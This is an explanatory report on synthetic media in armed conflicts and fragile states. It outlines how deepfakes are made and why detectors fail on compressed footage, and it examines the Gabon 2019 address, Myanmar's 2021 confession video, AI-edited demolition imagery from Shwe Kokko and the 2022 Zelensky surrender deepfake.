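# Synthetic media in armed conflicts and fragile states

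## How synthetic media is made and how wartime footage is checked

Synthetic media is audio, images or video that AI has generated or substantially altered. Its best-known form is the deepfake, which shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, such as a president ordering surrender. An AI-generated picture of a burning bridge that nobody bombed is synthetic media but not a deepfake. Vazquez Llorente, Gildea and anlen (2024) make the same distinction in *Audiovisual Generative AI and Conflict Resolution*, a study for WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video.

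Since about 2018, synthetic media has appeared in wars, coups and disputed successions, as have authentic recordings that large audiences took for fakes. Both matter because people in a crisis act on recordings before anyone has checked them. Whether a forgery can help topple a government or widen a war depends partly on its quality and partly on whether someone can expose it in time and be believed.

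### How the forgeries are made

A face swap puts one person's face onto another person's body in existing footage. The older method uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. An encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from them. Training adjusts both to make the rebuilt picture as close as possible to the original. For a swap, the software trains one shared encoder on two people and a separate decoder for each. The encoder learns to record what both faces have in common, such as where the head points and whether the mouth is open, and each decoder learns how one particular face looks in that position. To put a politician's face on an actor, the software runs the actor's face through the shared encoder and then uses the politician's decoder to produce the politician's face with the actor's expression. *Face Deepfakes* (Fernando,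 Priyasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a last step, in which the software blends the result into the frame so that colour and lighting match. Many later systems add another network, trained to distinguish generated faces from real ones, and train the face generator to produce images that this network classifies as real.

Face reenactment software animates a picture of the target's face using the head pose and expressions from a second recording. Lip-sync is a narrower technique that generates mouth movements to match a speech recording (*Why Fake?*, 2026). A forger can therefore take a genuine recorded address and replace only the mouth and the sound, keeping the real flag and office.

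The sound usually comes from a voice clone, synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. In a typical system, one network reduces recordings of the speaker to a numerical profile of pitch, timbre and accent, and another generates speech that fits both the profile and a script. Some systems use a spoken performance instead of a script and keep its timing. By 2020 some programs needed only a few seconds of recorded speech, and hours of speech by presidents and generals are available online. Checkers also have very little to work with, because an audio file contains no visual clues such as a skyline or shadows.

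A video generator produces footage from a written description, a still image or reference footage. Most current generators use diffusion. During training, developers add random noise to real pictures until nothing recognisable remains, and the network learns to remove it. To make a new video, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the description. A still image gives it more visual detail to work from. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave generators the first frame of real crisis videos and had them produce the footage that followed, which the researchers considered a plausible way to create misinformation.

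AI-altered footage is a real recording in which AI has inserted or removed people or objects. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) used an editing model to replace the person in 150 real videos with somebody from a reference photograph. Altered footage is harder to expose by checking its location than a fully generated scene. The streets in a scene generated from text are invented, so they won't appear on a satellite map. But if a forger adds surrendering soldiers to a real video of a crossroads, the map will show the crossroads where the caption places it.

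### What changed between 2018 and 2026

In January 2018, a standalone desktop program called FakeApp made face swapping accessible to hobbyists. But early systems had to be retrained for each person, good results often required hours of footage of the target, and the forger needed an actor to supply the performance. Later models could swap faces that were not in their training data, which removed most of that work.

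Whole-scene video generation came late. In September 2024, Vazquez Llorente and colleagues still judged text-to-video immature and knew of no use of video-to-video generation in any conflict. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made 2,420 clips of people speaking in public, using seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The three freely downloadable models took between 3 and 33 minutes per clip on a single data-centre processor. The researchers paid for access to the four commercial models through a single website. They left official statements out of the commercial set to comply with the platform's rules, but the services refused only six of their roughly 800 requests for casual addresses and studio interviews.

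Synthetic media now takes less skill and source material to make than it once did. The creator mostly needs to be able to write a description and choose the best result, and can work from a photograph or without any source material.

Synthetic video has also become more realistic. Viewers in the same study recognised 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes, which is close to chance, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two collections built around face swaps and talking heads. The study's clips were silent and five seconds long, so the result may not hold for a ten-minute speech by a president with familiar mannerisms. It is more relevant to war footage, which is often a few shaky seconds of strangers. For crisis scenes, Liang and colleagues found that reviewers identified 68.6% of clips from downloadable models and 52.9% of those from closed commercial ones. The figure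 for Seedance 2.0 was 40.7%.

### How checkers work, and what each method can show

Under the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a standard from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), investigators examine an item's source, file and content, and then compare their findings.

A checker usually begins by looking for earlier copies of the footage. A reverse image search looks across the web for pictures that match or resemble a frame from the video. This is the quickest way to catch recycled footage, which is authentic footage presented with a false place, date or description. *Open-source imagery is transforming investigations of international crimes* (Zarmsky, Koenig and McDermott, 2024) describes a video that news outlets ran in 2019 as a Turkish attack in northern Syria but that came from a gun range in Kentucky. A copy that predates the claimed event shows that the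 footage is recycled. If the search finds no older copy, the video may still be fake, since a newly generated clip has no older copy either. The earliest copy a checker finds may also not be the original because, as OHCHR warns, people may have shared the file by email or in private groups first.

Geolocation establishes where footage was shot by matching buildings, ridgelines or road layouts to maps and satellite images. It can be very precise, but it takes human work. Fact-checkers interviewed for *From Trust to Truth* (2025) reported that automated tools could find the city but struggled with the exact spot. Maps can also mislead. In *OSINT Field Notes #13*, Strick (2026) describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that somebody had hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of forest. The site reappeared as soon as investigators compared another provider's images. Geolocation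 also cannot show whether AI may have added something to footage of a real place. A clip generated from a real first frame will also pass, because its setting matches a real location.

Investigators date footage by measuring shadows, which give the time of day for a known place and date, and by comparing the weather with records. They also look for things that changed at a known time, such as a collapsed roof. These clues can rule out a claimed date more easily than they can prove one, because shadows and weather can look much the same on different days.

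Other recordings of the same event are stronger evidence. If three strangers filmed an explosion from three streets, the smoke, the sound delay and the passing cars should be consistent across the videos, and a forger would have to fake all of these details to match. But even consistent recordings may not show who was responsible. Authentic bystander videos showed the fire and damage after the October 2023 explosion at Gaza City's Al-Ahli hospital, but expert teams still published analyses that partly contradicted one another, as Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations, if we can’t trust our eyes* recounts.

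Forensic inspectors examine the file itself. Metadata, the information a device stores with a recording, may show the time, the camera and later edits, but it is easy to forge, and platforms often strip it when they convert an upload. Baydoun notes in *Geolocating White Phosphorus Plumes with Open Source Tools* that by the time a war photograph reaches a phone, people have screenshotted and forwarded it so often that little of the original data survives. Provenance records, which are signed data about a file's origin and edits, are meant to address this problem. Inspectors also look for physical impossibilities in the picture, such as inconsistent reflections. Finding one suggests that the image is fake or altered, but finding none proves less as generative models improve.

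Detection tools, software that estimates whether AI generated or altered a file, mostly fail on wartime material, although they are meant to do all this in seconds. Liu and colleagues tested 18 of them on 10,000 clips after applying the kind of compression social platforms use. With the threshold set so that a tool wrongly flags 1% of real clips as fake, the best one caught 14% of the fakes. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 clips, 100 of them fake. That tool would flag about 14 of the fakes and 9 real clips, and miss the other 86 fakes. If only 10 clips were fake, it would flag one or two of them and about ten real clips, so most of the clips it flagged would be real.

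The tools fail partly because they were trained on older generators and partly because compression removes the faint traces they rely on. The tool that did best on that test scored 0.93 before compression, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and fell to nearly 0.5 within five rounds of re-encoding. When Liang and colleagues simulated sharing on social media, the proportion of fakes that one family of detectors caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial product reached 90% accuracy on a collection of fakes that had circulated in 2024.

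In 2025, fact-checkers in Germany and Ukraine interviewed for *From Trust to Truth* said that human analysts spotted deepfakes faster and more reliably than tools did. But when 225 volunteers judged 22 clips for Liu and colleagues, they did about as well as someone who called every clip fake, and the 13 AI specialists among them did no better than the students. This is probably because the volunteers had only the footage, while fact-checkers can also look into the account that posted it, consult a map and make phone calls. The volunteers also mistook about one in three real clips for AI. Ordinary phone cameras drift in and out of focus and skew fast-moving objects, and these flaws look rather like the errors in AI-generated video.

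The remaining option is to ask people on the spot, such as residents, hospital staff and local reporters, or the person supposedly shown, who can appear in public and answer questions. Only they can describe the event itself, not just a recording of it. *Evaluating Digital Open Source Imagery* (Vazquez Llorente, Zarmsky and Murray, 2024) accordingly advises judges to treat online footage as a complement to traditional evidence. But witnesses can also be afraid, partisan or unreachable, and during a communications blackout nobody may be able to ask them. Sometimes no method settles the question, and the verdict should be "undetermined".

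### Four outcomes

An item can be fake or authentic, and its audience can believe it or reject it. In a hypothetical republic, the army is fighting rebels in the north. A garrison receives an order to withdraw in a cloned version of the army chief's voice, believes the fake and leaves. A generated video shows the president fleeing to the airport, but the president is addressing a crowd in the capital at that moment, so people reject the fake and joke about it. A shopkeeper films the shelling of a market, the hospital confirms the casualties, and the country believes the authentic footage.

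The remaining outcome, the rejection of authentic material, can happen in two ways. In the first, someone falsely dismisses authentic evidence as fake, and the benefit they gain is called the liar's dividend. For example, if a real recording leaks of the defence minister selling army fuel to the rebels, the minister might call it a voice clone while knowing it is real, and would benefit if enough people believed the claim or merely became unsure. The second is a perceived deepfake, authentic material that an audience believes to be AI-generated, and it can occur without anyone lying. The government might release real footage of a ceasefire signing, and viewers might decide by themselves that AI made it because the rebel envoy's hand looks wrong.

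The liar's dividend and the perceived deepfake differ in who starts the denial. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, a study of Sudan, attributes the first to politicians protecting their agendas and the second to a public protecting its biases. One can lead to the other, as when a minister repeats a rumour that began among viewers. A false denial brings no dividend if people still accept the evidence. Any side in a war can try to exploit the liar's dividend, and Alimardani and Rigot (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that all parties now do.

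Rejecting a fake does not always show good judgment. A person who dismisses everything the enemy posts will reject authentic evidence along with the forgeries.

### Fragile states and the measurement of effects

A fragile state is one whose government has weak control, capacity or legitimacy, so that shocks can lead to violence or collapse. A country can be fragile or at war without being both. Mohamed lists conditions that make such countries vulnerable to false media, including low trust in institutions, tight control over information, and limited familiarity with AI. These conditions affect a society's verification capacity, which is its ability to establish quickly whether an item is authentic and to have that finding believed. A ministry with an excellent forensic laboratory has little verification capacity if the public assumes that the ministry lies.

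Claims about the effect of a fake often confuse different measures, such as reach and belief. Reach is how many times an item was viewed or shared. It is easy to count but also easy to overinterpret, because the total includes people who laughed at the clip, people who shared it as a warning, and automated accounts. Belief is how many people thought the item was real. Surveys and experiments can estimate this, but in wartime researchers often have only the comments under a post. Mohamed analysed roughly the hundred most-liked comments on each post and cautions against inferring beliefs from them. People who comment are not a representative sample of the population, and they may write what suits their side.

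Consequence is what people did because of the item, such as when a unit withdrew, a crowd attacked or an ally suspended aid. This measure matters most for a state's stability, but it is the hardest to establish because the crisis that drew people's attention to the forgery would have led them to act anyway. Consequence also need not increase with reach, since a video with ten million views may change nothing and a cloned voice on the telephone needs to convince only one officer.

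## Gabon 2019 and Myanmar 2021: authentic videos taken for fakes

In 2019, soldiers in Gabon, in Central Africa, attempted a coup after the release of a video that was almost certainly authentic. Writers on deepfakes often say that the video was a deepfake and set off the coup attempt, but the soldiers did not call it fake. In Myanmar in 2021, a detained politician's televised confession was probably also real, although he was probably not speaking freely. Many viewers dismissed it as a deepfake, and free online detection tools seemed to confirm their view.

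### A president out of sight

The Bongo family had held Gabon's presidency since 1967, first through Omar Bongo and from 2009 through his son Ali. In October 2018 Ali had a stroke in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. By mid-November his government had announced that he had health problems but had not mentioned a stroke, and he was still abroad at the end of the year. In its *Communiqué sur la situation au Gabon* (2018), the African Union wished him a quick recovery but expressed concern about "certain developments" around his illness and urged the country's politicians and institutions to act responsibly.

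The vice-president disclosed the stroke only on 9 December, according to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (March 2019). Apart from that, the public had only a few official photographs and a silent video. Some people said the president was dead. Others thought the man in the pictures was a body double, according to Gizmodo's *‘Deepfake’ Claims Helped Lead to a Coup in Gabon*. In early December the daily L'Union (2018) quoted the spokesman of a Gabonese group who blamed the government and the ruling party for the false information. He said that their "hesitations and blunders" had encouraged it and that senior party figures had allegedly planted some of it.

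The government had a reason to say little about Bongo's health. If a president proves unfit to serve, Gabon's constitution puts the president of the Senate in charge and requires an election within 60 days. Julie Owono, director of the digital rights organisation Internet Without Borders, told Mother Jones that Bongo had not been able to designate a successor, so an early vote would have been open to candidates the ruling family had not chosen. Civil society groups concluded that the government had a motive to lie.

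On 31 December the government released Bongo's customary New Year address, a speech of about two minutes that he delivered from Gabon's embassy in Rabat, Morocco. In the text printed in L'Union's *Discours de présentation des vœux à la Nation* (2019), Bongo acknowledged "a difficult period" and said that he was better, as viewers could see, and would soon be home. When the newspaper asked why the speech was so short, his spokesman replied that the president had wanted to send his good wishes, not to convince anybody of anything. The spokesman then cited the same speech as proof that Bongo had recovered.

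Many viewers were not convinced. Bongo's right arm was strangely immobile, he mumbled through parts of the speech and some of his expressions seemed odd, according to a Politico article excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Welcome to the age of uncertainty* (2019). Critics counted about 13 blinks in two minutes, less than half the usual rate. Blinking mattered because the faces produced by early face-swap models rarely blinked, as the models were trained mostly on photographs of people with their eyes open. Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had run against Bongo in the two previous elections, argued that the video was a deepfake. He told Mother Jones that the face and eyes looked "almost suspended above his jaw" and moved out of sync with it, as if someone had fused parts of several faces into one.

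### What experts made of the video

Mother Jones asked two specialists whether the video was a deepfake, and neither would give a definitive assessment. Hany Farid, then a professor at Dartmouth College who worked on digital forensics, watched several other videos of Bongo and found that his speech patterns and face did not resemble those in the address. "Something doesn't look right," he said. Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed detection software, did not believe the video was a deepfake.

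A stroke can also produce a stiff face, a motionless arm and altered speech. In the same article, Marc Ona Essangui, an environmental activist who accused the government of hiding Bongo's condition, said he thought the video was real, the man in it was Bongo, and a stroke could explain the differences. His view deserves some weight because he also thought the president might be unfit to serve, which didn't suit the government.

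Critics also cited opposite features of Bongo's speech as signs of forgery. In a later interview with The Ballot, *Don't Trust Your Eyes, Don't Trust Your Ears*, Owono said her organisation had suspected a deepfake partly because Bongo lacked the stutter that people often have after a stroke. Other viewers were suspicious because he mumbled. Listening to the video cannot establish that it is authentic if both fluent and impaired speech count as signs of forgery.

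The evidence was firmer by September 2019, when *The State of Deepfakes*, a Deeptrace report by Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019), stated that later forensic analysis had found no signs of manipulation. Its account of the case does not name the analysts or describe their method. A month later, MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019), which drew on the report, gave the same result. *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*, a summary by the MIT Center for Advanced Virtuality, attributes Bongo's appearance to some mix of poor health, makeup and cosmetic surgery.

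The forensic result did not prove the video real, and Internet Without Borders still treated the question as open in the autumn of 2019. Better evidence came in August 2019, when Bongo attended a military parade and a Radio France Internationale correspondent reported on his physical condition. The deepfake theory had appealed to people because it explained how the government could show Bongo speaking if he was dead or unable to speak. Once he was visibly alive but impaired, the theory had little left to explain. The address should count as authentic, and the public's suspicion of it as a case of a perceived deepfake.

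### Did a deepfake cause the coup?

At about 5 a.m. GMT on 7 January 2019, a week after the address, armed soldiers seized the national radio station in Libreville, the capital. Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, who introduced himself as deputy commander of the Republican Guard, read a statement announcing a "national restoration council". Within hours an elite gendarmerie unit stormed the building. The government said two mutineers died. Security forces found Ondo Obiang under a bed in a nearby house. No wider mutiny followed. In 2021 a military court sentenced Ondo Obiang and two others to 15 years in prison, and the government granted an amnesty in 2025.

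The news site Financial Afrik (2019) published the full statement that day. Ondo Obiang began with the president's New Year address, which he said was meant to end the debate about Bongo's health but had instead strengthened doubts about his ability to do his job. He accused diehards in the regime of using Bongo as an object by staging "a sick man deprived of several of his physical and mental faculties", and he called the speech a disgrace to the country in the eyes of the world.

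So the officers cited the video as evidence that the president was unfit, not as a fake, and their argument works only if the man in it really was the president. When Ondo Obiang spoke of "manipulation" and of theatrics, he was describing how the people around Bongo had put him, a sick man, in front of a camera, though somebody looking for a deepfake allegation could seize on those words.

Many retellings give a different account. Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, repeats an earlier author's account in which the video triggered the coup and the military believed it was a fake. Owono told The Ballot that the officers had said they did not recognise the person on television as the president. She also said that the plotters were killed after their arrest, although Ondo Obiang lived to stand trial. Gizmodo describes how frustrated political opponents used the deepfake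 argument to justify taking action, then moves straight to the soldiers at the radio station, as though the soldiers had made the same argument. Ajder and colleagues more accurately write that the soldiers cited the video's odd appearance as proof that something was wrong with the president. But that sentence comes just after Moubamba's allegation, and it is easy to see how later writers confused the two.

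It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that talk of deepfakes may have deepened the general distrust, which in turn encouraged the officers. MIT Technology Review takes roughly this view and writes that the mere idea of deepfakes was enough to accelerate the unravelling of a precarious situation. The dates give this claim only limited support. Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* notes that the news site Gabon Review asked in January 2019 whether the video was a deepfake, and Moubamba's detailed argument appeared in Mother Jones in March, two months after the coup had failed. Some viewers no doubt raised the idea in the first week, but nobody has measured how many believed it by 7 January, or shown that any of the soldiers did. Rumours that did not depend on AI, that the president was dead or had a double, were circulating before the address.

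The officers also had older grievances. In their statement, they promised to stop the "confiscation of power" by the people who, they said, were behind the cowardly killing of young compatriots on the night of 31 August 2016, when violence followed Bongo's disputed re-election. His opponent, Jean Ping, had been ahead until the province of Haut-Ogooué reported its results, several days after the others. Official turnout there was 99%, a figure that a research note published by the French Ministry of the Armed Forces (2020) describes as hardly plausible, given the abstention recorded at polling centres in the same province. The soldiers also said that the president's condition had kept the state from working normally and that senior officers had put their own interests first. The timing may also have mattered, because the ruling party had just won an overwhelming majority in parliament and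 the country expected a new government on 11 January.

The address was therefore the officers' stated occasion for acting, but the disputed election and the president's long absence preceded it. An authentic video of an obviously unwell head of state could have had the same effect in a country where nobody had heard of deepfakes. The Washington Post's Fact Checker emphasised the government's secrecy instead. Its video on the case, as summarised in Poynter's *Coronavirus vs. Zika* (2020), showed how the lack of official information led to the coup attempt. The evidence supports this explanation better than the deepfake one.

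Both sides exploited the confusion afterwards. According to Internet Without Borders, the government censored almost all online news sites that had criticised the secrecy about Bongo's health. It withdrew the accreditation of the Radio France Internationale correspondent who had reported on the parade and threatened the news agency Bloomberg with legal action for revealing that Bongo was in hospital in Britain. Adler (2019) reported for the radio programme Radiolab that a group of opponents abroad trolled the president with tweets and videos that exploited the uncertainty. Any opponents who dismissed his appearances as fake while knowing they were real were benefiting from the liar's dividend.

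### The minister's confession

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021 and detained the elected leader, Aung San Suu Kyi. One of the first videos of the coup came from Khing Hnin Wai, an exercise instructor who was filming a dance routine in the capital, Naypyidaw, while a convoy of black vehicles drove up to a roadblock behind her. The scene looked so unlikely that many viewers abroad suspected she had used a green screen. The video was authentic, and she responded to the doubts by posting older routines she had filmed at the same spot.

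The more serious dispute began on 23 March, when the military government showed a recorded statement by Phyo Min Thein at a press conference and on television. He had been chief minister of Yangon Region, which includes the country's largest city, and soldiers had detained him after the coup. In the video he describes three visits to Aung San Suu Kyi's home, beginning in December 2017. He says that each time he asked his driver and secretary to stay in the car while he handed over $200,000 in cash and some gold. Eleven Media Group's *Myanmar’s SAC airs confession video of former Yangon Chief Minister* (2021) gives the totals as $600,000 and about 11 kilograms of gold. Aung San Suu Kyi's lawyers denied the accusation.

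Viewers noticed at once that the lips and the sound did not match. Some thought the head movements repeated, as they might in looped footage. The historian Thant Myint-U, who had met Phyo Min Thein dozens of times, wrote that the voice didn't sound like him at all, and a journalist who had interviewed the minister agreed, as KrASIA's *Did Myanmar’s military deepfake a minister’s corruption confession?* reported. Viewers then ran the clip through Deepware, a free website that estimates the probability that a video is a deepfake, and got a result of about 90%. Screenshots of such results spread quickly and looked like independent scientific confirmation of what people had already heard and seen.

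Sam Gregory, a programme director at WITNESS, was more doubtful. He considered two kinds of forgery, a face swap and a lip-sync to an impostor's words, and thought the second was the more likely suspicion. The copies online were too blurred to test properly for either, and he acknowledged that the broadcaster might have kept the quality low to hide a fake. But he found ordinary explanations for most of what people had noticed. Video compression saves data by discarding fine detail, and it blurs small, fast movements such as those of the lips. A frightened prisoner reading from a teleprompter in a bare room will not sound the way he does in a television interview.

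Gregory also reasoned that the military had no need to generate Phyo Min Thein's face, because it was holding him and could threaten him. "Words are probably being placed in the Chief Minister's mouth," he told Coconuts (*Is this guy for real?*), "but it is unlikely they are being placed there digitally." In March he still wanted further analysis of the audio, which he found hard to explain. That July, WITNESS (2021) wrote that the video "probably wasn't a deepfake". Gregory later stated flatly in a MediaCommons essay, *Deepfakes claims, deepfake detection and the forensic mindset*, that the video was a forced confession and that the detection tools had been wrong.

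He did not cite a new forensic test for this firmer verdict, but later events support it. Phyo Min Thein testified against Aung San Suu Kyi in a corruption case, and the military government released him with a small fine. If he would say these things in court, whether from fear or for his own advantage, he could have said them on camera. The video is best classed as authentic, though some doubt remains about the sound.

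Authentic here means only that the man said the words, not that he paid the bribes or spoke freely. Viewers who called the video a deepfake had good reason to distrust it, but a forensic laboratory might one day have refuted that claim, and the military could then have presented the refutation as proof of the confession. The objection that a prisoner's statement against his former leader is worthless as evidence holds even if the video is authentic. Gregory thought many people in Myanmar wanted the statement to be "an absolute fake", much as some supporters of Donald Trump had hoped that his concession speech of January 2021 was one.

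He also warned that if the public got used to rejecting any video that looked wrong, the army could hurt the protesters by rejecting citizens' phone videos in the same way. Those videos were an important record of the violence, in which security forces had killed at least 250 people by the time of the broadcast, according to a Burmese prisoners' support group. Disbelief in the confession did not stop the prosecution. By the summer, WITNESS noted, the military had added corruption charges against Aung San Suu Kyi that built on Phyo Min Thein's statements.

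### What a 90% score means

WITNESS observed that the people sharing the Deepware result did not know how or under what conditions such tools work, and had no expert to ask, a problem of unequal access. They read the score as a 90% chance that the video was fake. To calculate such a probability from a tool's output, a checker also needs to know how often the tool wrongly flags authentic clips of similar quality, and the base rate, which is the share of fakes among the clips that people find suspicious enough to test.

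The following figures are illustrative and do not describe Deepware or any other real tool. Suppose that 5% of suspect clips are generated, and that a tool catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 20% of heavily compressed authentic clips. For 1,000 clips, the results would be as follows.

| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Authentic | 190 | 760 | 950 |
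| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

Of the 235 flagged clips, 45 are fake, which is about 19%. In symbols, the probability that a flagged clip is fake is

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.045 / 0.235 ≈ 0.19.

The tool catches nine in ten fakes, but four of every five alarms are false because there are 19 authentic clips for every fake one. A pass is much more reliable, since only five of the 765 clips that pass are fake.

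The result depends heavily on the base rate. With these error rates, a flagged clip is more likely fake than real only if fakes make up more than about 18% of the clips tested. The confession was arguably no ordinary suspect clip, since the voice sounded wrong to people who knew the speaker. If that evidence had already raised the chance of a fake to 30%, the flag would raise it to about 66%. That would be enough to justify investigating the clip, but not announcing a forgery. The 66% estimate would also rest mostly on the judgment about the voice, which duress could also explain.

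A second detector helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Coconuts reported that viewers in Myanmar also tried a detector from Sensity. If two tools with the illustrative error rates made their mistakes independently, two flags would raise the probability that a video is fake from 19% to about 52%. But tools that both misjudge compressed video will tend to flag the same blurred authentic clips. If they always made the same mistakes, the second flag would add nothing.

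The percentage that a website displays can also cause confusion, because it is a score that the software learned to assign from a training collection, not the tool's success rate. Such collections often contain a far higher share of fakes than ordinary life does. Suppose that half of the training clips were fake and that the scores were accurate for that collection. A score of 90% would then mean that clips with that score are nine times as common among fakes as among authentic clips. If only 5% of the clips being checked were fake, a clip with the same score would have about a 32% chance of being fake, and compression that leaves traces resembling forgery would lower that figure further.

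Disputed recordings can be hard to verify even with professional help. WITNESS later set up a service that passes them to forensic specialists. In 36% of the cases the service analysed, some of the most advanced tools failed to give a reliable result.

### Altered pictures from Shwe Kokko

In 2026 investigators did report AI alteration in the Myanmar military government's material about demolishing buildings in Shwe Kokko, a town on the Thai border known for compounds where criminal groups run online fraud. On 25 May the government announced a crackdown there, supported by the Karen National Army, an allied local militia. State media reported that 77 of 322 illegal buildings would be demolished. By 11 June the government claimed to have demolished 56 high-rises. In BNI's *Myanmar junta claims it demolished nearly 60 cyber scam buildings*, a resident said the crews were knocking down empty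 shells by the river for show and avoiding the sites still in use.

Myanmar Witness, a project that investigates the conflict through open sources, compared the official account with other evidence. According to its *Shwe Kokko Scam Compound* (2026), the official pictures broadly matched the demolitions at first but began to diverge from July. Some buildings were not where the official account placed them, roofs and heights changed in the pictures before the reported demolitions, and some of the imagery was AI-edited.

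The Burmese news organisation DVB (2026) documents several discrepancies in the official accounts of the demolitions. On 10 July the government reported demolishing a blue-roofed villa, but a satellite image from 14 June shows a red roof at that spot. Official footage showed a four-level villa with six levels shortly before its reported demolition on 8 July. State media described a two-storey building as having 12 storeys, and seven-storey buildings as having 17. The evidence of AI editing is that images the Ministry of Information released of the demolitions of 8 and 19 July carry watermarks that some AI image tools leave in their output.

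A watermark shows that a picture went through an AI tool, but not what the tool changed, which could be anything from sharpening to an invented storey. Comparison with the real buildings helps, because both dates also appear in DVB's list of exaggerated heights. On 19 July the government reported destroying one 12-storey building where two three-storey buildings had stood. An exaggeration need not involve AI, however, since a false caption can also overstate a building's height. The full report, Myanmar Witness' *Shwe Kokko* (2026), treats manipulated floor heights and AI-edited imagery under separate headings.

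These images are AI-altered versions of a real place, and a simple location check tends to miss this kind of forgery. The investigators got further by identifying the individual building and looking up its roof and height in earlier images. This was harder because monsoon cloud hid the town from satellites for much of June and July.

DVB goes further than Myanmar Witness, calling the whole campaign a fabrication and writing that the military used generative AI to show destruction where none had occurred. Myanmar Witness concludes that the available evidence does not consistently support the official story and its pictures, and it does not try to establish which of the destroyed buildings had housed scams. Its narrower conclusion is safer, because its own comparison found that the early demolitions broadly took place as reported. DVB also links the pictures to a new law against online scams,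 which a human rights group described as a tool of military control, but the only basis for this link is that the law passed on 28 July, two days after the campaign ended. According to DVB, the fraud operations in Shwe Kokko continued after the demolitions.

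## Ukraine 2022–2024: forged statements by leaders

The Gabonese address and the Myanmar confession were authentic videos that people took for fakes. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, forgers made actual deepfakes of leaders on both sides. The best known, a video in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to surrender, has become the standard example of how to counter a deepfake, although it was unusually easy to counter.

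### The surrender video

On 2 March 2022, less than a week into the invasion, Ukraine's Land Forces asked their Facebook followers to imagine seeing Zelensky announce a capitulation on television. They wrote that such a video would be a fake "almost impossible to distinguish" from a real one, and that Ukraine would not capitulate. *Deepfake Zelenskyy surrender video is the 'first intentionally used' in Ukraine war* (Holroyd and Olorunselu, 2022) reproduces the post. Two state centres that counter propaganda issued much the same warning, according to KGW's *Ukraine warns Russia may deploy 'deepfake' of Zelenskyy surrendering* and IMI's *Russia will use deep-fake about Ukraine's capitulation* (2022). By the next morning, military intelligence had also issued a warning, which said that Ukrainians had "already stocked up on popcorn" for the Russian "masterpiece". *Intelligence* (Balachuk, 2022)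 quotes it at length. Warning an audience about a falsehood before it appears is called prebunking.

Around 12:30 on 16 March 2022, the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24 began to carry a fake statement in Zelensky's name. The text urged Ukrainians to give up their weapons and claimed that he had fled Kyiv after failing to take the Donbas region, according to *Russian War Report* (2022) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Hackers also put a deepfake video of him on the station's website. Some later accounts say that the deepfake also went out on television, but Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) describes only a summary of it in the ticker.

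In the video, which lasts about a minute, Zelensky stands behind a white podium in a dark green shirt and seems to ask Ukrainians to lay down their weapons and go back to their families. FBC News described a body that barely moved below the head and a distorted, almost gravelly voice. Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022) reported that the lips matched the words passably, but that viewers quickly pointed out that the accent was off. The BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh, in a post that Fortune (2022) reprinted, called it "among the worst of all time".

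By 12:59 the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda had published the station's notice of the hack and Zelensky's answer. Petrenko (2022), in *"Zelenskyy surrender" statement appears on live TV, President reacts*, quotes him calling the message a "childish provocation" and saying that only the Russian military should put down their weapons and go home. So the correction came about half an hour after the ticker. It is less clear when the video reached the website.

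Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed the video, though Twitter allowed copies that people shared to expose it as fake. One version on Twitter had more than 120,000 views. Users of the Russian social network VKontakte spread the surrender message further, and some Russian commenters thought Zelensky had posted the video in desperation and then changed his mind.

Pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging app Telegram soon admitted that the video was fake but boasted that it had made some Ukrainian troops surrender anyway, according to DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024). No such surrender is known. Nobody knows who made the video. The station blamed "enemy hackers", and most of the press blamed Russia, but *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey, Ching and colleagues, 2023) found no significant evidence that the Russian government was involved.

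The hack and the video date from 16 March. Petrenko's report carries that date and a time, DFRLab found that the video file on Telegram had been created that day, and the tweets that Twomey and colleagues collected peak between 16 and 18 March. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) dates the video to 2 March, which is when the Land Forces issued their warning. Both days were Wednesdays, which may have contributed to the confusion. Twomey and colleagues date the hack to 14 March.

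### Why it failed

John Scott-Railton, a disinformation researcher at the Citizen Lab, told Fortune that the deepfake failed because it was unconvincing and Zelensky could respond quickly. Sam Gregory of WITNESS also credited prebunking, the practice of warning people in advance. Press attention helped too. Journalists and fact-checkers in several countries were following the war hour by hour, and many published on the video the same day.

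A better fake would directly remove only the first of these conditions, but the others would then matter more. Because of the bad accent and stiff body, people could reject the video by themselves even if they knew nothing about Zelensky's whereabouts. Without those flaws, they would have had two convincing videos of Zelensky that contradicted each other. He could still have settled the matter by appearing in public and answering questions, as long as he was free to do so and people trusted him.

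The prebunking would probably have worked against a better forgery too. The Land Forces had told people to expect a nearly perfect fake and to reject the message itself, whoever seemed to deliver it, so the advice didn't depend on anyone spotting flaws. The drawback is that people would also disbelieve a genuine order to stop fighting. Byman and colleagues warn that soldiers who have learned to suspect fakes may discard legitimate orders.

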